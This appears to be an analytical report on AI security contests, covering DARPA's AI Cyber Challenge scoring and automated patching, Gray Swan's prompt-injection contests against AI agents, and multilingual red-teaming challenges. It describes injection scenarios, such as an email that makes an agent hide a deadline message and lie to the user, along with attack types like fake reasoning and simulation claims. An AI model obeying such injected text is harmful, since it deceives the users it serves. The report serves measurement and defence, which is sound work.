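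The multiplier barely penalized occasional errors. Suppose a system immediately submits a correct proof, patch and bundle for one flaw and earns 12 points. If it then submits one wrong patch, *r* falls to 75% and the system loses 0.05 points, while a correct patch for another flaw would earn at least 3. So a guess is worth submitting even if it has only a 2% chance of being right. The penalty grows quickly, to 0.75 points for three wrong patches and 3.8 for nine. But a system with no points in a challenge could submit any number of wrong patches without penalty, because the multiplier had nothing to reduce.

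### How Theori lost second place

Theori, a security company, was ahead of Trail of Bits before the penalties. The award slides by DARPA's programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give the points for each kind of submission:

| | Theori | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 58.1 | 52.5 |
| Patches | 110.3 | 101.2 |
| Assessments | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Bundles | 53.6 | 65.3 |
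| Total before penalties | 227.0 | 220.0 |
| Lost through the multiplier | 16.3 | 0.6 |
| Final score | 210.7 | 219.4 |

Without the penalty, Theori would have taken second place and won $1.5 million more in prize money. 44% of its submissions were accurate, compared with 89% of Trail of Bits'. Theori had about 20 correct patches out of 63, and Trail of Bits had 19 out of 24.

Team Atlanta, the winner, put Theori's overall accuracy into the formula and got a multiplier of 0.904, which would have left Theori with about 205 points. But the official rules apply the formula to each challenge separately. Most of Theori's errors came in bursts on one or two challenges, so it lost 7.2% of its points instead of 9.6%.

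Theori chose to risk submitting patches without proofs, allowing up to two for every patch with a proof, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). Trail of Bits and Shellphish submitted no unproven patches, and Team Atlanta switched off its system's ability to produce them. Team Atlanta does credit Theori with three correct patches for flaws Theori had not proved. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the bursts of errors came from generating many patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. If so, Theori's result is weak evidence against submitting unproven patches.

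### Fuzzing and language models found different flaws

All seven finalists used both fuzzing and language models, but in very different proportions:

- Team Atlanta's Atlantis contained several independent systems that worked in deliberately different ways, so that the rest could continue if one failed. It had three flaw finders and eight patching agents.
- Trail of Bits' Buttercup followed fixed procedures and used language models only where conventional tools struggled. The team avoided the most expensive models.
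- Theori's RoboDuck gave language models the most control. They drew up a list of possible flaws, discarded the unlikely ones and tried to trigger and repair the rest.
- FuzzingBrain, from a small university team, ran 23 separate language-model strategies. AI wrote more than 90% of its code.
- Shellphish's Artiphishell had 53 components, including one in which a language model wrote grammars for valid inputs.
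- BugBuster, from the university team 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzing to find flaws and used language models for starting inputs and patches.
- Lacrosse used language models to update a system that was almost ten years old.

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzing by running it on every harness that led to a planted flaw, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores. Over three runs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where programs more often expect highly structured inputs.

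The finalists found 22 flaws that this baseline missed, 14 of them in Java. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had a specific code change to examine. A language model could read the change, identify the flaw and work out an input to reach it. Triggering other flaws required a file in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or getting past a decompression step that gave the fuzzer no sign of progress. A language model could learn the format from the source code and write a short program to generate the file.

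Some teams also passed information between the two methods. Five teams gave the fuzzer the language model's inputs, including failed ones, because random changes can turn a near miss into a crash. Three teams also gave the language model information from the fuzzer, such as which code the fuzzer had not reached. Driller worked in much the same way in 2016, with a constraint solver instead of a language model.

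Both methods missed some of the same flaws. One required AES-encrypted, Base64-encoded input, and the language models made too many small errors producing it. In a harness for the PDF library PDFBox, one easily triggered timeout kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach deeper flaws.

### Stability explained most of the gap

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept working.

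| Team | Final score | Main trouble during the final |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Failed on every challenge from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Scored little after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | Scored little after the fourth phase, and submitted many wrong patches |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | Submitted many wrong patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | Had several faults, including a wrong limit on language-model spending |
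| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | Lost most of its patch points to a submission bug |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | Main scheduler ran out of memory |

Wireshark probably caused the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori. Its 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each, roughly a terabyte in total, which could fill a system's disks. After its scheduler crashed, Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and nothing else. The bug at 42-b3yond-6ug was especially damaging because the team had earned more points for proofs than any other team except Team Atlanta.

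The winning system, Atlantis, also had a serious flaw that Team Atlanta noticed only hours before the deadline. Atlantis skipped patching for files with "fuzz" in their path, since these normally belonged to a harness. But the organisers' test projects had names beginning with "ossfuzz", so Atlantis would not have patched anything in them. The team fixed the rule, although the projects in the final turned out not to have such names.

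Systems also lost points through smaller mismatches. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but systems that ran it only once discarded a valid proof.

The choice of challenges made stability matter even more. The later phases included Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks (a tool for getting round internet censorship), and ordinary fuzzing could find most of the flaws planted in them. The organisers had meant these challenges to test patching and the removal of duplicates, but a system mainly had to still be running to score on them.

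Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system with only their baseline techniques would have finished in the top three. That is plausible, but nobody built such a system. They tested fuzzing and patching separately in good laboratory conditions and gave the patching agents the organisers' crashing inputs. A more cautious conclusion is that about half the flaws required no new technique to find or repair.

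Reliability deserves points, because maintainers need a system that can handle awkward projects. But if a contest reports only the total score, an unreliable system looks as though its methods don't work.

### Wrong patches that pass every automatic check

Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* points out that testing can show that a patch is plausible but can't fully establish that it is correct. Automated checks can confirm that the code compiles, that the known input no longer crashes it and that the project's tests pass, but they can't guarantee that the patch has removed the flaw or left the program's other behaviour unchanged.

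To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues tested MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent from Team Atlanta's system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model contestants could have used. For each flaw, the agents received a crashing input and the crash report. Experts then read every patch that passed the automatic checks.

| | Flaws with a patch that passed | Patches the experts judged correct | Passing patches that were wrong |
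|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 | 46% |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 | 38% |

Both agents correctly repaired about half of the flaws, although their patches passed the automatic checks for more than 80%. Some patches limited how many times an infinite loop could repeat but did not correct the mistake that made it infinite. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program used more and more of it.

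The most accurate large entrants had a smaller share of wrong patches than the baselines, which Zhang and colleagues put at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. The comparison is rough, because the entrants' figures are the shares of their counted patches that the organisers marked incorrect, which may include some that failed an automatic test. The entrants also patched different sets of flaws. The more accurate systems tended to take extra precautions, such as testing a patch against several crashing inputs or asking a language model to criticise it. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct, although the flaws it patched may have been easier.

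Ordinary problems can also make a team's own tests overstate how well its system patches flaws. *PatchIsland* reports that Team Atlanta's patching system repaired 84 of 92 flaws in internal tests and 31 of 43 in the final. One of its agents could repair a particular Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, but in the final, building Wireshark used up most of the 30 minutes the system allowed for each flaw.

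Better models have reduced wrong patches but not eliminated them. In February 2026, researchers from the winning team tried ten combinations of coding agent and model on the same 63 flaws and checked all 630 results by hand. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination repaired about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. About 20% of the best combination's passing patches were still wrong. The model mattered more than the agent software.

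Across all ten combinations, reviewers found 145 patches that passed the checks but were wrong. Of these, 55 changed what the program normally did, 38 hid the symptom, and 28 added a check that was too weak. In Log4j, a Java logging library, several agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols when the correct repair was to disable it.

The team also had a model choose among the passing patches from different agents. With three candidates, this generally matched or beat the best single agent. That could help a contestant, but an organiser who used it to judge patches would still need human reviewers to measure how often the model was wrong.

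### What changed after the semifinal

The semifinal lasted one day and used five projects. A team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. The final dropped this requirement and tested patches against everyone's proofs. The semifinal formula in DARPA's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide v3* (2024) also included a diversity multiplier, which DARPA dropped for the final.

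Each semifinal project had taken the organisers a lot of engineering work. For the final they used projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, which already had harnesses and build tools. They also let the teams run their systems on ordinary cloud servers instead of in a tightly restricted environment.

Practice may have been the most valuable addition. *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), by a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, reports that the team scored nothing on some semifinal challenges because its system could not build the software. Before the final, the organisers held internal trials and then three unscored rounds under realistic conditions. In the first unscored round, the team's fuzzers stopped halfway because they had accumulated too many starting inputs. In the second, its agents hit the language models' rate limits.

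DARPA released the revised rules on duplicate patches on 6 June 2025, a day after the last practice round had opened and 20 days before the final. The same contestant says the team wrote two new components in response, so late that testing them was "a nightmare". The submission bug that lost the team most of its patch points may have been connected to this late work. Organisers should settle the scoring rules before the last practice round so that teams can practise under them.

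DARPA reports that the semifinalists found 37% of the planted flaws (22 of 59) and the finalists found 86% (54 of 63). *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), DARPA's announcement of the winners, originally gave 77% for the finalists, but the organisers later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, the total that Zhang and colleagues also use. The announcement also says that the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 68% is 43 out of all 63 planted flaws. They patched 80% of the 54 they found.

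Some of the increase from 37% to 86% must reflect better systems, but the final also used different projects and gave teams much more time, and lkmidas estimates that its budgets were hundreds of times larger. The organisers could have measured progress by running the semifinal systems on the final's challenges with the same resources.

### Why the logs could not settle which techniques worked

A system that didn't report a flaw may have been unable to find it, or may have crashed, run out of time or held back a low-confidence patch. Zhang and colleagues often could not tell which, because teams had uploaded only some of their records and the organisers had designed the logging for live monitoring and scoring.

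Better logs would have helped only partly. Atlantis stopped working on a flaw as soon as one of its patching agents produced a patch that passed the checks, so nobody can tell from its logs whether the other seven agents would have succeeded.

Spending is also a poor guide. The teams that spent most on language models generally scored highest, but this is weak evidence that the models earned the points, because a crashed system neither spent money nor scored, and Shellphish's system ran with the wrong spending limit. Trail of Bits calculates its own cost per point at $181, compared with $263 for Team Atlanta and $151 for Theori. These figures measure how efficient each run was, including the effect of any outages.

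The best test would put all the techniques on one platform with equal resources and remove them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues considered this too expensive and ran the baselines instead. The baselines show which flaws were easy, but not how much each part of a finalist's system contributed.

### How to score the next contest of this kind

An organiser should base the penalty for an error on the burden it puts on the people who would use the system. A maintainer takes about as long to reject a bad patch whether or not the same system has sent good ones before. A fixed deduction for each wrong patch would reflect this better than DARPA's multiplier. If a correct patch earns 6 points and a wrong one loses 2, submitting a patch raises the expected score only when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The organiser can choose the deduction so that this threshold matches what maintainers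 would accept. The organiser should publish scores both before and after deductions, so that readers can distinguish a system's ability from its caution.

The organiser should also enter simple baseline systems and run them under the same conditions as the competing systems. These would show which challenges were easy and how much reliability alone was worth. For example, the final had 13 alerts to assess, eight of them correct, so a system that called every alert correct would have got eight right. The best team got ten right and Shellphish got nine, but with only 13 alerts, these advantages are too small to show much skill.

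People should read some of the patches that pass the automatic checks, and all of those that could decide a prize. Zhang and colleagues needed about one person-week to review each baseline's patches. At that rate, one person could have read all 202 counted patches from the seven finalists in about a month. A larger contest could review a random sample from each team. If 20% of a team's patches were wrong, a sample of 50 would usually give an error rate within about 11 percentage points of the true one. That is enough to distinguish a careful system from one that is wrong half the time, but not to rank two good systems.

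Finally, every team should have to keep the same records of which component produced each submission, what that component had tried before, and whether the system was running normally at the time. The organiser can then report outages separately and rerun the best systems with individual components switched off. A contest that gave its top three teams $8.5 million could have afforded a few such reruns. The seven finalists together spent about $359,000 on computing and language models, and the most expensive system accounted for about $103,000 of that.

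## Measuring AI agents under public attack

Anyone who can put text in the emails or web pages an AI agent reads can try to deceive it through prompt injection. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge faced no attempts to deceive them while they worked. Gray Swan has run two large public contests to measure how often prompt injection succeeds against agents. The same model can look nearly safe or highly vulnerable in the results, depending on what the organiser counts.

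*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers the spring 2025 contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, covers the later one, called the injection contest below.

| | Spring 2025 contest | Injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
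| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

### How a scenario works

Each scenario in the injection contest combined a harmless request from a user, a place for the attacker's text, a harmful action and the criteria for success. In one, the user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary to the user. If the attack works, the user misses the deadline without knowing anything went wrong.

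Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real open-source projects and records of real coding sessions. For the computer-use scenarios, they made simple websites and put the attacker's text in places such as adverts and sidebars.

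Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action the agent had to take and which tools it had used so far. A real attacker would rarely know this much. But contestants had only one chance to influence the agent in each attempt, with no follow-up message. The organisers also asked for the filters that some companies put around their models to be turned off, so the contest tested models more than finished products.

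The attackers had unusually good information, but others with more skill, time or money could still have used it more successfully. The success rates are therefore not an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, although the organisers call them one.

The 2025 contest also allowed direct attacks through conversation, such as persuading a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records or a sales agent to charge $350 for insulin with a legal price cap of $35. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The two kinds of attack had different goals, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of how the attack reached the agent, but it is large enough to justify a separate contest on indirect attacks.

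### Deciding whether an attack worked

In the injection contest, a program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as calling a tool with particular details or running a particular command. A language model then read the agent's reply to the user and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. The attack had to score at least 7 on each one. One criterion was always concealment, so an agent that carried out the attack but told the user about it might not count as broken. Some scenarios also required the agent to give a false explanation.

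The organisers judged 32 scenarios with both a program and a language model, seven with only the program and two with only the language model. They removed the attacker's text from the language model's input so that the text could not influence its judgement directly, but the attacker could still dictate the agent's reply, which the language model had to read. The organisers based the threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

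Automated judges also made the first decision in the 2025 contest, and experts from the UK and US government institutes handled appeals. Appeals mostly correct cases where a valid attack was rejected, because participants have no reason to challenge a success awarded in error. The organisers applied a stricter judge before reusing any attacks in a benchmark, but *Gray Swan*, a reference page on the company, says that the company and Anthropic later found and corrected grading issues in that benchmark.

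Small judging errors matter most for the models that are most resistant to attack. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, a judge that wrongly accepts one in 200 failed attacks will roughly double the reported success rate. The best protection is an exact check on the agent's action. People should also read a sample of the judge's decisions so that the organiser can estimate and correct for its errors.

### Hidden names and uneven effort

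Attackers might concentrate on a famous model or one with a reputation for being easy. Gray Swan (2025) kept all the models anonymous in the first contest. In the injection contest, each participant saw a different set of made-up model names in alphabetical order, and the website selected the first by default. This made the default model effectively random and made it hard for participants to tell each other which model was weak.

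Hiding the models' names also made the ranking more credible, because attackers couldn't favour a company. This mattered because companies whose models were in the contest helped to pay for it and design the scenarios, and Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed it. The choice of scenarios could still have suited some models better than others.

Effort was uneven across participants and models. About 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity in the injection contest. Participants made 19,600 attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

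The organisers argue that the ranking still reflects differences between the models. Most models in the injection contest had between 130 and 160 attackers each, the success rate did not clearly depend on the number of attackers, and the order was mostly stable over time. This argument is convincing for the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.5% and Opus 4.5 at 0.5%, but much less so for the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%, where a few skilled people could have changed the order.

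Successful attacks on each model also rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the contest ended. If participants had been running out of ideas, the success rate would have fallen.

### How the measure changes the verdict

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, hidden or not | About 2% | About 16% |
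| Scenarios that someone broke at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

The scenario figures exclude four scenarios that the organisers used only in a trial round. The 2% for Opus 4.5 is its 0.5% success rate divided by about 24%, the share of harmful actions that the organisers found also passed the judge of the reply.

The second row may matter more to a user than the first, because an agent that sends private files to a stranger has leaked them even if it then admits it. Requiring concealment makes sense because a hidden attack does more damage, but an organiser should report the rate with and without that requirement.

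The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt, per submission or per session. Participants in the injection contest could look at an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. Successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In the 2025 contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the average rate in the results, which count sessions, was 12.7%.

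A low rate per attempt also says little about what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. That is a useful warning for a company whose agent reads thousands of messages a day, but attempts are not independent.

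Scenarios differ in difficulty. Participants made about 324 attempts per scenario on Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. An average success rate of 0.5% could come from one scenario where attacks succeed 1% of the time and another where they never do. After 139 attempts on each, an attacker would have a 75% chance of breaking the first scenario and no chance of breaking the second.

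Attempts on the same scenario also depend on each other. An attacker who gets close will refine the same text, while one who keeps rewording a hopeless idea gains almost nothing. On one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and more than 99% with 100.

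The share of scenarios broken is also a flawed measure because it rises with attackers' effort. In 2025, participants eventually broke every model on every type of behaviour tested, so the measure could not distinguish between the models. The most informative result is a curve showing the share broken after one, ten and 100 attempts, with the same number of attempts on each model.

### Attacks that fail the second time

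The organisers of the injection contest reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Many failed even on the model they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, and the organisers say the less robust models were no more consistent.

A language model's responses vary, so a single run can overstate or understate how well an attack works. An attack that works half the time is still dangerous, because three tries give an 88% chance of at least one success if the runs are independent. An attack that failed once might have worked on the next try. Running every attempt several times would have been too expensive, but an organiser can afford to repeat the successes and a sample of the failures.

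In the reruns, attacks also transferred much better from robust models to weaker ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, although they worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 contest, where models from the same company also shared weaknesses.

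The organisers infer that attacks on robust models exploit something more fundamental in how language models follow instructions. That may be right. Another possible reason is that the people who broke Opus 4.5 were more skilled or had already refined their texts on other models, and 44 attacks is a small sample. Either way, prizes should reward a success against the strongest model more than one against the weakest. The 2025 contest offered a prize for the total number of successes, which mainly rewards people for attacking easy targets.

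Some attack texts worked almost unchanged across many scenarios. In the injection contest, one participant submitted 63 very similar texts telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, and together they succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers sorted all the attempts into 27 general types, with success rates from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for text that imitated the agent's own reasoning. The order is only a rough guide, because the people who used each type differed in skill. But no type stands out enough that blocking it would fix the problem.

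### More capable models are not always harder to fool

In the injection contest, attacks tended to succeed less often against models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was weak (−0.31), and with 13 models it could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were harder to break.

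The 2025 results were similar. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capabilities but clearly different robustness, and GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. More reasoning before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini. Reasoning may have helped Kimi K2 in the later reruns, where attacks succeeded 30% of the time with it and 35% without.

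Neither contest isolated the effect of capability, because models from different companies also differ in training, and most but not all models in the injection contest ran with reasoning off. Robustness most likely depends on how much a developer trains for it. A user can't assume that a new model is safer because it is better at science or coding.

### From contest attacks to system cards

After the 2025 contest, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks for the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran it on 19 models. One attack per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, and ten broke nearly all of them on most models. The attacks also worked straight away on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

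Gray Swan kept the ART benchmark private so that developers could not fit their models to it. It published the test environment from the injection contest but few of the attacks. It gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open models, and gave the UK and US government institutes all of the attacks. Sharing attacks helps developers fix weaknesses, but it also lets them train on texts much like those in the benchmark, so their next score may no longer come from a true held-out test.

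Anthropic has been the most visible user of these benchmarks. It includes results in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic reported ART results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score from its own test with known attacks, Google published no prompt-injection results, and Meta used a different benchmark.

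Claude models had nearly saturated ART by summer 2026. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced it with a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from the injection contests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows how often attackers succeeded within 15 attempts. The Decoder also reports the summer figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5.

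| Model | Summer 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | – | 9.2% |
| Most other models | – | 24% to 53% |

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it included. It also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some cases. All these scores predate the model announced on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

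### Lasting gains or familiar attacks?

Opus 5 and Fable 5 were the same models in both columns of the table, but attacks on them succeeded more than twice as often after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed the set-up so that an older model answered when safety filters for cyber or biology requests blocked the newer one. This probably didn't cause the increase, because attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often when the older model answered. The new scenarios and attacks seem to have been harder to resist, so the summer scores were partly specific to the attacks in that version.

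The gains are still real. Even on the larger version, Opus 5 did much better than most other companies' models, although Gray Swan tested it without its special safeguards against prompt injection and the others may have had theirs on. In the reruns after the injection contest, the same attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had written 344 of the 2,679 attacks for the older model, which could exaggerate the improvement. But even if all 344 had worked on it again, the rest would have succeeded about 37% of the time.

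Anthropic recognises that bias and reports that models usually do worse on attacks from a contest in which they were targets, so it now leaves such models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it also removes the older models that readers would need to see whether a new one had really improved.

The organiser should keep one unchanged model in every contest as a reference. If attackers get better, their success rate against that model should rise, and the organiser can compare it with their success rate against newer models. An openly available model would suit this because no company can withdraw or update it. The organiser should also publish separate scores for old and new attacks.

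Agents look less secure in tests with adaptive attacks than on the benchmark. VentureBeat reports that attackers never broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt success rate only to 57.1%.

Graphical interfaces were also the main remaining weakness of Fable 5.1 on the fixed benchmark. Attacks there succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases, compared with 0.3% for coding and none for other tools. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but those tests ran in Anthropic's own software. According to Anthropic's later system card, browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still succeed on newer models if the additional safeguards are off.

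### Ranking findings instead of counting successes

OpenAI's 2025 challenge on Kaggle asked people to look for safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. Teams submitted written findings, and a jury chose the best. One of the winners, ndurner, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the challenge received more than 600 submissions and that 15 teams presented their work at a final workshop.

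Gray Swan's contests had found that fake reasoning worked, and one team offered an explanation of why. They got past a model's rules with invented reasoning about a nonexistent policy. They then trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise which part of a conversation a text belonged to. The classifier gave similar results for the invented text and the model's own reasoning about policy. The attack also worked on o4-mini, a model the team could not inspect.

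That kind of result is hard to get from a contest that pays for each success, since an explanation earns nothing extra. Open weights made the analysis possible, and the team published its code so that others could repeat it. But a contest judged on written findings can't measure how often attacks succeed, and its jurors have to compare very different discoveries, which makes the ranking more subjective than a count. An organiser could run both kinds of contest on the same model and use the written findings to explain the most common successful attacks.

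At least one other finding from the challenge was useful elsewhere. ndurner had studied how polite or culturally specific language could get past a model's safeguards, and the report on Singapore's next contest cites a paper by Durner on the same subject.

### Testing agents in other languages

Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, in late 2024, tested language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. It had more than 350 participants from nine countries, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The second, in January 2026, was a capture-the-flag contest about leaking private data. IMDA, the government agency that ran it, reports in its *Challenge Report* (2026) that more than 80 people from 14 countries attacked seven simulated applications in English and then versions of them in a regional language.

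A success meant making the application reveal a secret string, so the judging was simple. The contest lasted three hours. Harder challenges were worth slightly more points, and their value fell as more people solved them. IMDA calculated success rates per attempt for four broad kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the intention through wording | 48.2% | 58.9% |
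| Using unusual spellings or encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Hiding the request inside a technical task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

IMDA concludes that the regional versions were generally more vulnerable. Its figures support this clearly for attacks that used unusual spellings and encodings, but less clearly for attacks that relied on wording. Technical tasks showed almost no difference between English and regional versions, and appeals to authority or custom worked better in English. The regional figures also average many languages and two underlying models, and IMDA does not report the number of attempts behind its percentages.

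In an earlier summary, IMDA (2026) describes an application whose secret took 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This is a single case, and the application had been instructed not to worry about security. To measure the effect of language, an organiser should have native speakers write equivalent attacks and run each one many times.

The contest also showed that two people could use the same attack and get different scores, so one run isn't enough to judge an attack. A Cambodian participant asked an application the same question in Khmer with two different secret strings, and it revealed only the second. The organisers had given each person a different string to prevent cheating, and IMDA suspects the string affected the outcome. Ordinary variation in the model's responses could also explain the difference.

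Contestants found attacks that translating English attacks would have missed, which is the strongest argument for this format. Singaporean participants had more success with everyday Malay than with formal Malay translated from English. Vietnamese participants solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but the same approach did not work on applications in other languages. A company that sells an agent in several countries needs to test it with attackers who know how people there speak.

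### Applying the four questions

General kinds of attack have kept working against informed defenders for longer than individual attack texts have. Attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning worked in the spring 2025 contest, the gpt-oss challenge and the injection contest. Models have become much better at resisting known attacks, but the results for graphical interfaces show that adaptive attackers could still break at least some models in 2026.

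The attacks often worked on models that had not been in the contest, which is good evidence that the weaknesses were not limited to a few targets. The evidence about real products is weaker because Gray Swan simulated the agents' surroundings, usually gave attackers more information than they would have in practice, and left out some of the protections that customers get. Measuring the remaining risk would require a contest on deployed products, with their filters and permission checks.

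Some developers use the benchmarks, but mid-2026 system cards show that far from all of them did. Anthropic's reports also show why a benchmark is useful for only a limited time. In little more than a year, ART went from breaking nearly every model to being too easy for the Claude models. Newer attacks also exposed weaknesses that the first version of ART's replacement had understated.

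## Keeping systems under attack: product hacking contests and cryptographic standards

Gray Swan's contests used simulations, but in two older kinds of competition, people attack real systems. In product hacking contests, they break into software that anyone can buy or download. In public selections of cryptographic standards, they spend years attacking designs that governments and companies intend to adopt.

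### Pwn2Own

The best-known product hacking contest, Pwn2Own, began in 2007, when the prizes included the laptops that contestants broke into. ("Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a system.) The Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws for the security company Trend Micro, runs the contest. The organisers publish a list of target products and the prize for each. Contestants prepare their attacks in advance, then get a few short attempts at a fully updated machine. An attack that worked a week earlier can fail because the vendor has just released a fix.

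Winners must disclose everything they used. If an attack combined several flaws, they must describe each one and the order in which they used them, according to the security company Penligent. Vendors then have 90 days to release a repair before the Zero Day Initiative publishes the details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. A deadline discourages vendors from leaving a flaw open for years, but a very short one would let attackers learn about the flaw before users had the repair. Repairs can take longer than 90 days. The repair for a critical flaw in Redis, a widely used database, came 140 days after the May 2025 contest exposed it.

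*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants in Berlin earned $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days over three days in May 2026. One team, DEVCORE, won $505,000 of that.

### Single repairs or safer products?

Pwn2Own clearly gets individual flaws repaired, but there is much less evidence that it makes products harder to attack in general. The best evidence is probably from Firefox. In 2025, two groups took control of the part of the browser that displays web pages, but neither escaped the sandbox, the barrier between that part and the rest of the computer. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, credited recent changes to the sandbox's architecture. So the improvement stopped more than one attack, although Mozilla had reasons to strengthen the sandbox even without a contest.

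The 2026 results are less encouraging for a contest in its 19th year. Trend Micro reports that contestants exploited well-understood kinds of flaw in Microsoft's Exchange, SharePoint and Edge. This could happen even if the contest has had a wider effect, because new code brings new flaws and contestants choose whatever still works. A fair test would compare products that had been in the contest with similar ones that hadn't, but no such comparison seems to exist.

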